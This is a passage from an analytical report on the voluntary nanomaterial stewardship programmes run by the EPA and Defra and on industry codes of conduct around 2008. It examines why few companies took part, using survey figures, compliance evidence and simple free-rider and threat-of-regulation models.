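The 18 possible new chemicals are the most concrete of these gains. The EPA reviews new chemicals, and it had already used these reviews to require gloves and respirators for some nanomaterials and to limit releases into the environment. The agency followed up with several companies that needed to file notices or enquiries about their nanotubes and fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules). Some manufacturers had been confused about the law, and in October 2008 the EPA published a statement that nanotubes are legally distinct from graphite. But the 18 included materials still in research, and the agency had not made a formal decision on any of the 18. As Technology Law Source pointed out, the submissions could also expose companies to enforcement, because they gave the EPA information about possible breaches of the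 law it enforces.

The overlap with the OECD list is less impressive. It counts types of material, so one report on one silver particle is enough to cover silver. The OECD had also chosen materials already in commerce or about to be, so a programme that included BASF, DuPont and Evonik was unlikely to miss many of them.

In November 2005 the EPA's National Pollution Prevention and Toxics Advisory Committee had suggested judging the programme by the rate of participation, the amount and quality of the information, the adequacy of companies' precautions, and the lessons for future regulation. Participation was far below the EPA's forecast. The agency had not yet analysed how useful or complete the data were, and it had collected descriptions of precautions without establishing whether they worked. It conceded that further progress was needed on all of the committee's criteria.

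The response to the In-Depth Program suggested to the EPA that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials", and the agency said it would consider using TSCA to require both reporting and testing. The companies' reluctance was probably the programme's most useful finding.

### The Environmental Defense Fund's criticism

Denison, who had been a member of the advisory committee, complained in January 2009 that the EPA had ignored advice from more than three years earlier to develop mandatory rules as a backstop alongside the programme and to limit the Basic Program to six months. He had an interest in showing that the committee had been right, but the EPA's launch notice supports him on the rules. When a commenter reminded the agency that the committee wanted it to start work on using its TSCA reporting powers to complement any voluntary programme, the EPA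 answered that it would "continue to consider" the timing and use of those powers. "Ignored" is too strong for the time limit, since the agency set a six-month target, but it then kept the Basic Program open for the full two years.

EDF also complained that the EPA could not tell whether a participant had reported all of its nanomaterials or only some, a problem the group said it had predicted. The agency admitted the same uncertainty in its interim report. But this makes it harder to accept another of Denison's conclusions, that the scarcity of health data confirmed that few nanomaterials had been properly studied. If companies were choosing what to send, some may have had studies they did not share.

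Other critics agreed that the results were poor but doubted that TSCA would do better. In *Out of Hibernation*, a post for the Center for Progressive Reform, an American think tank, Matt Shudtz (2009) argued that the agency could use its reporting powers to obtain only existing data, which would not help if companies had done no research. He also doubted that it could order new tests, because TSCA required evidence of risk first and the agency still lacked it. The NMSP might have supplied that evidence, but very little of what companies sent concerned hazards.

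### The final report

The EPA promised a more detailed report and evaluation for early 2010, with the missing analysis of data quality, a better estimate of coverage and a full account of what the agency had learned from reviewing new chemicals. It does not appear to have published it. *EPA Needs to Manage Nanomaterial Risks More Effectively* (2011), by the EPA's Office of Inspector General, states that the agency discontinued the programme in December 2009 because of the limited response. It reports 29 companies, 123 materials and four companies in the In-Depth Program, the same figures as in December 2008. The EPA's *Supporting Statement for a Request for OMB Review* (2015) still cites the interim report's coverage estimate, which suggests that the agency had no final report to use.

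The figures may be unchanged because nobody joined in the programme's second year, not even the seven organisations that had promised to report, or because the EPA received more submissions but never published a new total. The auditors mentioned no test results from the In-Depth Program.

They called industry's participation "minimal" and found that the EPA still lacked the exposure and toxicity data it needed to regulate nanomaterials effectively. They also called the NMSP "a positive step" in working out how to gather information, in a section on achievements that they added after the agency complained that their draft had left out much of its work. By then the EPA had turned to drafting compulsory rules, and it issued its reporting rule for nanomaterials in January 2017. *At last* (Denison and McCormick, 2017) described this as long-awaited.

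## What did the industry codes of conduct promise, and were they followed?

While Defra and the EPA were asking companies for data, other organisations were writing codes of conduct for companies and laboratories that handled nanomaterials. BASF wrote one for itself in 2004. By the end of 2008, DuPont, a group of Swiss retailers, the European Commission and a British partnership that included the Royal Society had published others. Adopting a code was less risky than reporting, because most codes did not require a company to send a regulator anything. Even so, few organisations seem to have adopted the British and European codes, which had the broadest aims.

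### The Responsible Nano Code

The British code began in 2006 as a project of the Royal Society, the Nanotechnology Industries Association and Insight Investment, a fund manager that saw possible problems for investors. The Nanotechnology Knowledge Transfer Network, which linked companies with researchers, joined later. The partners announced the project in July 2007. Lord Selborne, chair of the working group, said businesses faced "technical, social and commercial uncertainty", according to the Royal Society's *'Responsible NanoCode' for business to be developed* (2007).

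Eight companies joined the working group, including BASF, Unilever, Johnson & Johnson and the supermarket chain Tesco. The group also included academic scientists, the trade union Amicus, the consumer group Which? and the development charity Practical Action. Greenpeace joined later, according to *The Responsible Nano Code*, an account from SocietyInside, the organisation of Hilary Sutcliffe, who ran the project.

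After a public consultation, the group agreed on seven principles in May 2008. The table shortens the wording in Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology accountability* (2008).

| Principle | What an organisation would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Board accountability | Make the board, or a senior executive or committee, accountable for its work with nanotechnology |
| 2. Stakeholder involvement | Identify the people with an interest in that work, engage with them and respond to their views |
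| 3. Worker health and safety | Ensure high standards for its own workers and consider workers at other stages of the product's life |
| 4. Public health, safety and environmental risks | Carry out thorough risk assessments and minimise potential risks |
| 5. Wider impacts | Consider social and ethical effects and contribute to addressing them |
| 6. Business partners | Encourage suppliers and customers to adopt the code |
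| 7. Transparency | Report regularly and clearly on how it is implementing the code |

The May 2008 principles set out what each organisation "shall" do, but *The Responsible NanoCode* (Collinson, Alarcon and colleagues, 2010) printed them with "should" instead.

The group also suggested examples of good practice for carrying out each principle, such as having a policy on how a company advertises and sells nanotechnology products. Adopters were expected, but not required, to "comply or explain" by stating publicly, usually in an annual report, how they followed the code or why they did not.

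The founders planned to check compliance. A subgroup led by Rachel Crossley of Insight Investment was to turn the examples into detailed criteria by September 2008. In 2009 an independent body would use the criteria to benchmark a selection of organisations, possibly including some that had not adopted the code. Including them could have shown whether adopters behaved any better than other companies.

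The founders launched the code in October 2008, but the full benchmarking does not seem to have taken place. According to SocietyInside, Cranfield University won the contract to take the code forward but could not obtain funding. Its researchers did run a pilot, mainly to test the questionnaire. They interviewed companies and academics face to face and looked for evidence that the interviewees were following the principles. In their article for Labmate Online, the researchers called the pilot "limited in scope" and did not say how many organisations they interviewed or give any results for them. They quoted one executive, who said that taking part had helped the company focus on best practice. The founders had planned an independent assessment, but Crossley, Sutcliffe and staff of two other founding organisations were among the article's ten authors.

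The number of companies that adopted the code is unknown. The Institute of Technology Assessment reported in December 2010 that nobody was monitoring the code. It said a few organisations had adopted the original or a modified version, including the European food and drink industry's confederation and forumnano, a German industrial alliance. Forumnano made following the code one condition for its "nano-inside" quality seal, which one product had obtained.

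In September 2010 Collinson and colleagues described the code's acceptance by industry as "encouraging". *Synthesis report on codes of conduct, voluntary measures and practices* (Mantovani, Porcari and Azzolini, 2010), a comparison of codes published the same month for an EU-funded project, concluded that companies had done little to implement it. The report's conclusion is more credible, because Collinson and colleagues were assessing their own work and gave no figures.

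Collinson and colleagues were also encouraged by a House of Lords committee's report on food, which recommended that the government support voluntary codes. But the committee wanted codes to have effective monitoring, which this one lacked.

### The European research code

The European Commission adopted its code for nanotechnology research in February 2008 and invited governments, universities and companies to follow it. It too had seven principles. CORDIS's *Commission adopts code of conduct for responsible nano research* lists them: meaning, sustainability, precaution, inclusiveness, excellence, innovation and accountability. "Meaning" required research to be understandable to the public and to serve people's well-being, and "precaution" required researchers to anticipate possible harm and take proportionate steps against it.

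In some respects the Commission went further than the British group. It opposed funding for research that would violate fundamental rights, and opposed research aimed at human enhancement. But it supplied no indicators or checklists and appointed nobody to check compliance. It planned to review the code every two years.

The same EU-funded project, NanoCode, surveyed opinion on the European code between August and October 2010. Its ten partner organisations, in seven EU countries, Switzerland, Argentina and South Africa, invited people who planned, managed, funded or regulated nanotechnology research to take part. *Stakeholder's Attitudes towards the European Code of Conduct for Nanosciences & Nanotechnologies* (Grobe, Kreinberger and Funda, 2011) analysed 304 replies to an electronic questionnaire. France supplied 116 of them, but on most questions the French answers were close to the average.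 The partners also interviewed 118 people and held focus groups with 35.

Six of the seven principles each had the support of more than 80% of respondents. But only 156 of the 298 respondents (52%) had heard of the code before the survey, although they were supposed to be experts. In the French sample, which included more people from ordinary laboratories, awareness was about 30%.

Adoption was lower still. Only 118 people answered the question about whether their organisation had adopted the code, and 25 of them said it had:

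25 ÷ 118 = 21% of those who answered the question

25 ÷ 304 = 8% of everyone who took part

People whose organisations had not adopted the code were probably more likely to skip the question, in which case the true share was somewhere between the two. Even the figure of 25 may be too high, because several people from one organisation could reply. About half of those who answered also believed that their government had adopted the code, but only the Dutch government had. It was making compliance a condition of public funding for nanotechnology research.

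In an earlier Commission consultation, the rate was higher, with about 19 of 49 respondents (39%) saying they were applying the code (Ruggiu 2014, *Responsibilisation phenomena*). This figure is probably less representative, because people who reply to a consultation about a code are more likely than most to be using it.

Ruggiu blames the low compliance partly on the code's unclear language. The accountability principle caused the most trouble. In the NanoCode survey, 52 of 296 respondents disagreed with it, and one asked whether Einstein should be held responsible for Hiroshima. In German and French the word for accountability is close to the word for legal liability, and German organisations wanted the principle changed before they would discuss adoption. The unclear language explains why some well-informed people held back, but not the low compliance among the half of the sample who had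 never heard of the code.

In the survey, 58% of respondents agreed that voluntary codes need "teeth", meaning enforcement and monitoring. Of the 33 business respondents, 22 agreed, a larger share than among researchers. The business sample was small, and the measures respondents suggested ranged from audits of a company's own assessment to compulsory compliance, but the result does not fit the idea that companies simply wanted codes they could ignore.

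### The DuPont framework

DuPont and Environmental Defense, as the Environmental Defense Fund then called itself, published the Nano Risk Framework in June 2007 after nearly two years of work. This was a procedure for deciding what to do about one particular material in one particular use. It had six steps:

1. Describe the material and its intended use.
2. Profile its properties, hazards and possible exposures, from manufacture to disposal.
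3. Evaluate the risks and decide how to deal with gaps in the information.
4. Assess ways of managing the risks.
5. Decide whether to go ahead, record the reasons and act.
6. Review the decision regularly and when new information appears.

When data were missing, a company could assume a reasonable worst case and continue the procedure. It had to gather more information as the material moved from the laboratory towards the market. It recorded its evidence, assumptions and decisions on a worksheet.

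DuPont first tried the framework on three materials, including Light Stabilizer 210, a titanium dioxide additive that protects plastics from sunlight. Many of its particles were larger than 100 nanometres, so it only partly fitted the usual definition of a nanomaterial. Before selling the additive, DuPont used the framework to profile its hazards and how people might be exposed to it. The company published the completed worksheet, and Semiconductor Digest covered it alongside the product's launch. DuPont also submitted the 52-page worksheet to the American stewardship programme, where the EPA posted it beside a 35-page assessment of a DuPont polyester. Outside toxicologists could therefore read and dispute DuPont's reasoning.

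The second trial, on carbon nanotubes in plastics, produced a list of questions to answer before any product left the research stage. The third, on iron nanoparticles for cleaning polluted groundwater, raised questions about the particles' physical safety and where they would travel, and DuPont chose not to pursue the material until it had answers (Environmental Defense, 2007). This is the clearest case in which a code appears to have changed what a company did. However, the account comes from the framework's two creators, and DuPont was only evaluating the material, so it may have given up little by waiting.

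DuPont made the framework mandatory in its own product reviews, so its managers could enforce it on staff, but no outsider checked that they did. It is less clear how widely other companies used it. Mantovani and colleagues rated its implementation as "high" but didn't give a number of users. They also reported criticism that it favoured large companies, because small developers lacked much of the necessary information. Environmental Defense replied that the framework was flexible enough to allow for incomplete testing, especially at early stages.

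### The Swiss retailers' code

The Swiss retailers' association, whose six members included the supermarket chains Migros and Coop, published a code in 2008. The retailers promised to sell only products they considered harmless and to tell customers openly which ones contained nanomaterials. To give retailers the information they needed, a supplier first filled in a basic questionnaire. If the product involved nanotechnology, the supplier then completed a "precautionary matrix", a government-designed form for estimating possible risk, and the retailer used the answers to decide whether to stock the product.

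The six companies dominated Swiss retailing, so a manufacturer that refused to answer could lose much of its Swiss market. This made the code much less voluntary for suppliers than for the retailers. Mantovani and colleagues rated its implementation as high within Switzerland, but also recorded objections that it did not explain how anyone would verify compliance and included no sanctions or procedure for updates. The rating is therefore good evidence that the big retailers signed up, but weaker evidence that suppliers' answers were complete or true.

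Their high rating of the chemical industry's codes needs more caution because it covers BASF's and Bayer's nanotechnology codes together with Responsible Care, a worldwide safety programme that began in the 1980s. Responsible Care has many members, but its charter does not mention nanomaterials.

### Judging compliance without a safety level

Regulators had not agreed on safe exposure limits for most nanomaterials, so inspectors could not measure the air in a factory and compare the reading with a limit. Codes could still require companies to assess risks, put someone in charge and publish what they knew, and most of the requirements above are of these kinds.

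Some of these duties are easy to check, such as naming an executive responsible for nanotechnology or publishing a yearly report. Duties that depend on words such as "thorough" and "high standards" are harder to check. Suppose two companies sell the same nanotube. One spends an afternoon reading published studies, and the other pays for a 90-day inhalation test. Both can say they have carried out a thorough risk assessment under the British code's fourth principle, because there is no agreed minimum.

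BASF's code has a similar weakness. The company promised to market a product only if it could guarantee the product's safety on the basis of all available scientific information. When very little information is available, this could mean that BASF should sell nothing or that it could sell almost anything, depending on how strictly one reads the promise.

The Responsible Nano Code set no performance levels and gave no guidance on definitions or measurement, and its founders accepted that it was not an auditable standard. The science was immature, which justified some of this caution, but other organisations were more specific under the same conditions. The NanoKommission, a German government forum that published its own principles in 2008, told companies that until international standards were ready, they should explain why they considered their test methods adequate. An auditor can check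 whether a company has given this explanation, and a scientist can judge whether it is sound.

Companies could also have outside inspectors certify their systems for managing nanomaterial risks. The German inspection company TÜV SÜD and a Swiss firm, the Innovation Society, offered a certificate called CENARIOS. Inspectors assessed a company's staff, organisation and procedures, but did not have to declare any product safe. By December 2010 only one company had begun the process, according to the Institute of Technology Assessment, which described it as complicated and tedious.

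### Did codes spread good practice before law was possible?

Supporters of the codes never presented them as a replacement for law. Collinson and colleagues wrote that the British code offered guidance while legislation was incomplete, and that clearer principles might help legislators later. Linda Fisher, a DuPont vice president, hoped the framework would help governments draft appropriate regulations. *The Responsible Nano Code* (2007), the Royal Academy of Engineering's response to the consultation, added that an aspirational code could express a company's commitment to responsible practice, which a list of penalties could not. On this view, it is unfair to fault the codes for lacking enforcement, because they were meant to get companies to adopt sensible habits early.

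The codes probably led to some practical precautions inside large companies. BASF based a guide to handling nanoparticles safely at work on its code. Bayer recommended that its staff work with nanomaterials in pastes or suspensions where possible, and use closed equipment or effective ventilation. Companies could take these precautions before toxicologists agreed on a safe dose. But both companies already had specialists in chemical safety, and the industry's many small firms without such staff had more to gain from a shared code.

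The best information on these smaller firms comes from a Cardiff University study for Defra, *An examination of the nature and application among the nanotechnologies industries* (Groves, Frater and colleagues, 2009). The team searched for anything that 78 companies had published online about their social responsibilities. All were based in the UK or did substantial research or manufacturing there. The team analysed 68 documents, collected between September and November 2008, and then interviewed people from 15 companies and 7 public bodies.

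86% of the smallest companies and 73% of small and medium-sized ones had reported nothing online about nanotechnology or any other responsibility. A firm can take good care of its workers without writing about it, and many of these firms sold only to other businesses, which may not have asked for a public report. The Responsible Nano Code was only just being launched, so the figures are a baseline rather than evidence that it failed, but they show how far most small firms were from the regular disclosure that its seventh principle required.

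In their interviews, Groves and colleagues found that most of the 15 companies were already taking a precautionary approach to workplace risks, driven by existing regulations. Practice varied much more at other stages of a product's life, such as use and disposal. The workplace finding is harder for the codes' defenders to explain, because general safety law had encouraged some of the good practice that the codes were meant to spread, even though it wasn't written for nanomaterials. The team still favoured voluntary measures, and in June 2009, eight months after the British code's launch, it recommended that regulators promote "an effective industry code of conduct".

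Nobody seems to have repeated the Cardiff count, so it is unknown whether small firms changed their habits. For large companies, *Nanotechnology, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Sustainable Business Practice* (Wynn, Jones and Metin, 2026) examined what 12 companies that use nanotechnology, including BASF, DuPont, Intel and GSK, publish about their responsibilities. It found plenty on climate, water and staff welfare, but little or nothing specific on nanotechnology. The sample was small and chosen partly for convenience, and some companies may now regard nanomaterials as an ordinary part of chemical safety. But if the codes had created a lasting habit of disclosure, it should be visible among companies of this size.

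Mantovani and colleagues concluded that a voluntary measure was likely to be well implemented only if companies imposed it on themselves or if it carried definite rewards or penalties. The cases here broadly fit that conclusion. DuPont's managers could stop a product, Swiss retailers could refuse to stock one, and the Dutch government could withhold a grant. Insight Investment, a founder of the British code, might have used its position as an investor to press companies in a similar way. But it would have needed to know which companies were falling short to do so fairly, and the benchmarking meant to identify them never got beyond a pilot.

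## Why did so few companies take part?

Companies stood to gain very little from joining the American stewardship programme, and they feared that a submission would attract unwanted attention from regulators, campaigners and journalists. *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (Abbott, Marchant and Corley, 2012) gives this as the most important reason for the low turnout, based on what people from industry and government said at a conference at Arizona State University in March 2011. Companies also did not know what the EPA would do with their data, especially in the In-Depth Program. Some were unsure whether their products counted as nanotechnology, and others did not want to describe them that way. The EPA did not know which companies to approach, and the industry was too varied for one or two trade associations to represent it.

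People at a conference have reasons to be tactful, and a company that kept quiet because of a worrying test result would be unlikely to say so there. Comparing cases is therefore more useful than relying on testimony. Several comparisons are possible because governments and researchers approached nanomaterial companies in different ways, and the consequences of refusing varied.

Abbott and colleagues also give a later count of 31 companies and 132 materials for the American programme, taken from an EPA web page updated in 2011. In December 2008, the EPA had 29 participants, and seven more organisations had promised to report. If the later count is right, at least five of those seven never did.

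### Secrecy, cost and the word "nano"

Many respondents to Defra's consultation had predicted that companies would hold back data to protect trade secrets. But both governments promised confidentiality, and Dow Chemical used it to report three materials to the EPA without letting the agency publish what they were. If competitors had been the main worry, one would expect many confidential submissions, but most companies submitted nothing.

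Some companies that did not report to the EPA may have told Wall Street analysts about their nanomaterials. Schmidt (2009), in *Nanotechnology-Related Environment, Health, and Safety Research*, quotes Julia Moore of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, who said that analysts knew which companies used nanomaterials and how, but would not share the information for free. Moore wanted more disclosure, so she was not a neutral source. But companies had a reason to talk to analysts, who could help them find investors, and no comparable reason to talk to the EPA.

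Secrecy probably mattered more to small firms. Kuzma and Kuzhabekova (2011), in *Nanotechnology, voluntary oversight, and corporate social performance*, compared the companies that took part in the American programme. Older and larger companies, which had many businesses besides nanotechnology, tended to send more of the requested information, including health and safety data, and to claim less of it as confidential. A young firm with a single product has more to lose if a rival learns how it makes that product. It is also less likely to employ a toxicologist or have old test reports, so the same pattern would appear even if secrecy made no difference. The comparison covers only participants, so it gives no direct evidence about the companies that stayed out.

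The time needed to report is a more convincing explanation for the small firms. The EPA's estimate of 154 hours for a Basic Program submission is nearly four weeks of one person's work, and the agency believed that most nanotechnology manufacturers had fewer than 20 staff. The EPA estimated an average of 107.5 hours per response for its later compulsory rule, about 30% less, which suggests that a shorter request had been possible. Defra agreed in 2006 that it should keep the burden on small firms low, but thought its proposals already did so. It accepted forms that companies had prepared for other governments, and it did not expect anyone to fill in every field. A small firm could therefore have sent Defra a page or two, and the time needed is a weaker explanation for why small firms did not do that.

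Companies were reluctant to use the word "nano". An investment analyst told Schmidt that companies that did not use nanomaterials had begun to say so in their shareholder reports. The head of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an American trade group, complained that interest groups had discouraged companies from advertising their use of the technology by exaggerating its dangers. The EPA offered to list participants on its website, perhaps as a form of public recognition, but a company that had just taken "nano" off its packaging would have seen the list as a reason to stay away.

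### How companies answered other surveys

The Swiss got a much better response than Defra or the EPA. Between 2005 and 2007, a Swiss occupational health institute surveyed the country's use of nanoparticles. It first telephoned 198 companies that seemed likely to make or use them. According to the Institute of Technology Assessment, almost all the safety officers were willing to answer. Nearly a quarter of the companies said they made nanoparticles and about a fifth said they used them, in amounts from a few grams to thousands of tonnes. The Swiss institute then surveyed about 1,600 companies, selected statistically from the clients of the Swiss accident insurer. From their answers it estimated that 0.63% of Swiss industrial companies made or used nanoparticles.

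Defra also telephoned companies, in 2008, and got four submissions at most, so the telephone alone does not explain the Swiss researchers' success. Defra's callers wanted a data submission, whereas the Swiss researchers asked about materials, quantities, workers and precautions, which a safety officer could answer from memory. The Swiss were also occupational health researchers, while Defra was the department that would have proposed any new rules. Either difference could have mattered. One weakness of the Swiss results is that the pilot study counted particles of up to 1,000 nanometres, so some of these companies were handling ordinary fine powders and had little to be nervous about.

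Australia also kept the questions fairly simple, but the answers went to a government chemicals scheme. The Nanotechnology Industries Association lists two Australian calls for information, in 2006 and 2008. In the second, officials asked what types and volumes of nanomaterials were in use and what data companies held about them. Australian officials told the OECD that the response was low. This shows that a short list of questions was not enough by itself, though one Swiss success and one Australian disappointment cannot prove that companies were avoiding regulators.

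Germany tried a third approach, working through industry. In early 2006, the federal occupational safety institute wrote a questionnaire with the German chemical industry association, whose members made up about 90% of the industry, and sent it to the members that worked with nanomaterials. Participating companies helped draft the questions, which covered quantities, protective equipment and workers' health. Several respondents to Defra had recommended using a trade association like this. *Review of Safety Practices in the Nanotechnology Industry* (Gerritzen, Huang and colleagues, 2006) found that the institute had not published the response rate, so we cannot tell from the German survey whether using a trade association worked.

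Gerritzen and colleagues also describe two attempts by one Japanese research team. The team emailed a questionnaire on risk management to 21 American and 11 European companies. Four replied that they were interested, but none completed it. The team also invited ten Japanese companies to two days of meetings, and all ten gave presentations. The researchers left individual companies' presentations out of their report because the subject was sensitive. The questionnaire may have failed because the emails went to the wrong people, but the companies at the meetings were wary too. When the researchers suggested a system for telling the public how each company dealt with safety, participants objected that it could raise questions of liability and lead to demands for information they could not supply.

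Low response rates have continued. *Results of the 2019 Survey of Engineered Nanomaterial Occupational Health and Safety* reports that 45 of 573 eligible companies (8%) took part, and that other researchers had sent more reminders and given companies more time without getting even modest response rates. *Producers of Engineered Nanomaterials*, a study of what would persuade companies to join a health monitoring programme, received responses from 43 companies but could not use 19 of the questionnaires. Seven managers confirmed that their company worked with nanomaterials and left the rest of the questionnaire blank.

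By these standards the American stewardship programme did rather well. The EPA approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and its 29 participants equalled about 18% of that total. Jim Willis, who directed the agency's chemical control division, told Schmidt that this was "pretty good responsiveness for a volunteer program", although he added that hundreds of nanomaterials had gone unreported. Turnout was therefore low partly because companies ignore most requests that take up staff time and have no consequences. Survey researchers can tolerate a low response rate if they draw a proper sample, as the Swiss did, and estimate the rest, but a regulator who needs to know which materials are on the market cannot estimate them from a group of volunteers.

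### Was the science to blame?

Disagreement among toxicologists about how to test nanomaterials may explain why so few companies took part. The two parts of the American programme made very different demands of companies, so comparing them helps to test this explanation.

The EPA's Basic Program invited companies to submit information they already had. Manufacturers could report what they sold, how much they made and how their customers used it without a toxicologist's help. Yet the EPA estimated that about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale went unreported. Disagreement about toxicity tests cannot explain why companies did not report even the names of these materials.

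Confusion over definitions probably accounts for only a small part of the gap. Some companies, such as makers of fine powders, might have been unsure whether the programme covered them. But the EPA based its estimate largely on what suppliers were advertising as nanomaterials, and a company that advertises silver nanoparticles has little doubt that it sells nanomaterials.

The Basic Program's results cannot show which of the other explanations is right, because a company that feared an inspection and a company that could not spare the staff would both have sent nothing. The results also do not show that the unsettled science was harmless. It may well explain why the submissions contained so little on toxicity, and it could also have discouraged reporting indirectly. If regulators have agreed on a safe limit, a company can compare its results with the limit before sending them. Without one,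 it has to guess how officials will interpret the data, and a cautious lawyer will assume they will interpret it unfavorably.

The low turnout for the In-Depth Program, which only four companies joined, is harder to interpret because every explanation predicts it. Participants would have had to help pay for new tests that experts might later dismiss. They would have received no reward, and the tests might have produced a bad result that they could not then forget.

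A better test came shortly after the programme closed. The EPA had begun using its powers over new chemicals to require a 90-day inhalation study for each new carbon nanotube product. In response, twelve companies formed the NanoSafety Consortium for Carbon in March 2010. According to Abbott and colleagues, they wanted to agree with the EPA on a set of representative materials and test only those, which would cost less than testing every product and still give the agency enough data to make decisions. They sent the agency a proposed agreement in April 2011.

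This was close to what the EPA had offered in the In-Depth Program, but three times as many companies now wanted to do it. Toxicologists still disagreed, as they had when the programme ended three months earlier, but each company now had to pay for its own study unless it shared the work, which was cheaper. The comparison is imperfect because the EPA had also named a particular test, which removed some of the uncertainty about what would satisfy it, and because the companies had only proposed testing, not produced data. Even so, this is the best evidence that companies would help produce new safety data while the science was still unsettled if refusing was expensive.

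### Why a sensible company might stay silent

A successful voluntary scheme might have benefited companies as a group by persuading governments that a compulsory one was unnecessary. But each company would have paid for its own report, and others could have shared the benefit without paying for one, which economists call free-riding.

A firm has less reason to report when its industry has many companies, because each report does less to prevent regulation. Suppose that a report costs a firm 10,000 and that escaping regulation is worth 500,000 to each firm. If each report in an industry of 100 firms lowers the chance of regulation by half a percentage point, reporting is worth only 2,500 to the firm, less than it costs. In an industry of five, where each report lowers the chance by ten percentage points, it is worth 50,000.

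| | 100 firms | 5 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one report | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fall in the chance of regulation from one report | 0.5 points | 10 points |
| Value of that fall to the firm that reports | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| Reporting firm's gain or loss from its own report | −7,500 | +40,000 |
| Gain to each firm if all of them report | +240,000 | +240,000 |

In both industries, if every firm reported, the chance of regulation would fall by 50 percentage points. That is worth 250,000 to each firm, or 240,000 after the cost of its report. But in the larger industry, which has 100 firms, a firm that reports spends 10,000 to gain 2,500, whatever the others do. So none of them reports, and each misses out on the 240,000. In the smaller industry, each firm gains more from its own report than the report costs, so they all report. If the same 50 points were split evenly among a different number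 of firms, reporting would pay whenever there were fewer than 25.

Nanotechnology looked more like the larger industry. The British trade department estimated that 372 organisations in the UK were involved in micro- and nanomanufacturing, and Lux Research, a market analysis firm, thought that up to 1,000 companies could be making or using nanotechnology. There are far fewer leading AI developers, which changes the incentive to take part.

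For nanomaterials, reporting may have made regulation more likely, not less likely as the example assumes. The EPA could not order tests on existing chemicals, and Defra would not bring in new controls, without evidence, most of which companies held. A company that sent in hazard data might have been giving regulators grounds to regulate its own product.

Suppose instead that each report in the example raises the chance of regulation by as much as it lowered it before. A firm in the larger industry now loses 12,500 by reporting, and would lose 2,500 even if the report cost nothing to write. A firm in the smaller industry loses 60,000. Each report has more effect when there are few firms, so firms in a small industry have more reason not to report if the reports are likely to contain bad news.

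Participants in the American programme also had a more immediate legal worry. The EPA found 18 possible new chemicals in their submissions, which could have led to enforcement. *Interim Report Lukewarm Response to EPA's Nanoscale Material Stewardship Program* (2009), a post by Technology Law Source, said several companies should be relieved by the agency's disclaimer that its findings were not an official position. Once the EPA published its interim report in January 2009, any company thinking of joining could read about these findings. Only two more participants appear to have joined that year. The programme had already slowed, so the report may not have been the cause, but it is unlikely to have encouraged companies to join.

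### Threats and rewards

The usual economic account of why companies join voluntary agreements is that they expect something worse if they refuse. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a polluter who negotiate while a law is possible in the background. In its simplest form, the polluter's side of the calculation is:

*c* ≤ *p* × *L*

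Here *c* is what the voluntary agreement would cost the company, *L* is what the law would cost it, and *p* is the probability that the law will pass if there is no agreement. If the law would cost 500,000 and the company puts the probability at 20%, it should accept any agreement that costs up to 100,000. If it puts the probability at 1%, it should refuse to pay more than 5,000, which would not cover the invented report above. A stronger threat therefore leads more companies to take part and to agree to do more. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) concluded that such agreements could leave the environment better or worse off, depending partly on the strength of the threat and on which side had more bargaining power.

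A single polluter has no other firms to free-ride on. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) extended the idea to an industry of many firms, which faces an emissions tax unless the industry as a whole meets a target. They found that some firms still have an incentive to take part, even though the others benefit without doing so.

The example of 100 firms shows how this can happen. Suppose the government announces that it will regulate the industry unless at least 60 firms report, and everyone believes it. If 59 firms are reporting, the next one can save itself 500,000 by spending 10,000, so it reports. None of the 60 can then drop out without triggering regulation. The other 40 pay nothing, and the 60 may resent that, but each of the 60 is still 490,000 better off than under regulation.

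This works only if firms expect enough others to join. A firm that expects to be one of ten is better off not spending the money. A strong trade association could bring the 60 together, but nanomaterial companies were spread across chemicals, cosmetics, textiles and electronics, and no association could do this for all of them.

A mandatory backstop makes the threat of regulation believable because companies know what they will face, what result will trigger it, and that it will take effect without years of further argument. Neither Defra nor the EPA had one. The EPA issued its reporting rule in January 2017, seven years after its voluntary programme ended, so companies that ignored the programme in 2008 because they doubted the agency would act soon were right about the timing.

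Governments can also offer rewards, which have the advantage of going only to the companies that take part. Innes and Sam (2008) contrast two EPA programmes. The 33/50 Program encouraged companies to cut their toxic releases, but the agency did not promise participants any relief from normal enforcement or threaten non-participants with extra scrutiny. Its later Performance Track offered participants less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of their water permits. Similarly, the EPA's Sustainable Futures Initiative gave a quicker review to manufacturers that screened their new chemicals by approved methods.

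The nanomaterials programme was much closer to the 33/50 model. The EPA had good reasons to refuse the exemptions and amnesty that commenters wanted, since an exemption would have weakened any later rule and an amnesty would have excused companies that had broken the law. A faster review would have carried less risk. Legal scholars also proposed some liability protection for companies that tested their products voluntarily, which would have dealt with companies' fear of creating evidence against themselves.

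### Lessons from earlier American programmes

Much of this was known before the EPA opened its programme. In 2007, Hansen and Tickner, in *The challenges of adopting voluntary health, safety and environment measures*, reviewed a sample of the more than 200 voluntary environmental programmes in the United States over the previous twenty years. Nanowerk's *Implementing successful voluntary nanotechnology environmental programs appears to be a challenge* (2007) lists what they found in the successful ones:

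- clear incentives, such as lower costs, good publicity and technical help
- signed commitments and regular progress reports
- information of good quality
- openness about the programme's design and results
- the threat of something harsher, such as legislation, if companies did not co-operate

Hansen told Nanowerk that the threat of regulation worked best when combined with technical support, progress reports and favourable publicity. The review does not establish how much each element contributed, and the features that successful programmes share may not be why they succeeded.

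They then compared the list with Defra's scheme, which was a year old. Defra had consulted widely and explained the scheme's structure clearly, but it offered companies little technical help and little good publicity. The scheme had no signed commitments and no way to check the quality of the data. Outsiders could not check the data either, because all the submissions were confidential. Defra added technical help only in the scheme's last months.

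The EPA's High Production Volume Challenge is the most instructive of the earlier programmes, because it had two things that the nanomaterial schemes lacked. In 1998, the agency invited chemical companies to supply basic safety data on about 2,800 chemicals that the United States made or imported in quantities of at least a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) a year. Governments had already agreed through the OECD on a standard set of tests for such chemicals. The EPA also warned that it would use its legal powers to order tests on chemicals that nobody volunteered to cover. Companies eventually sponsored about 2,200 of them, through the programme itself or a parallel international effort:

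2,200 ÷ 2,800 = 79%

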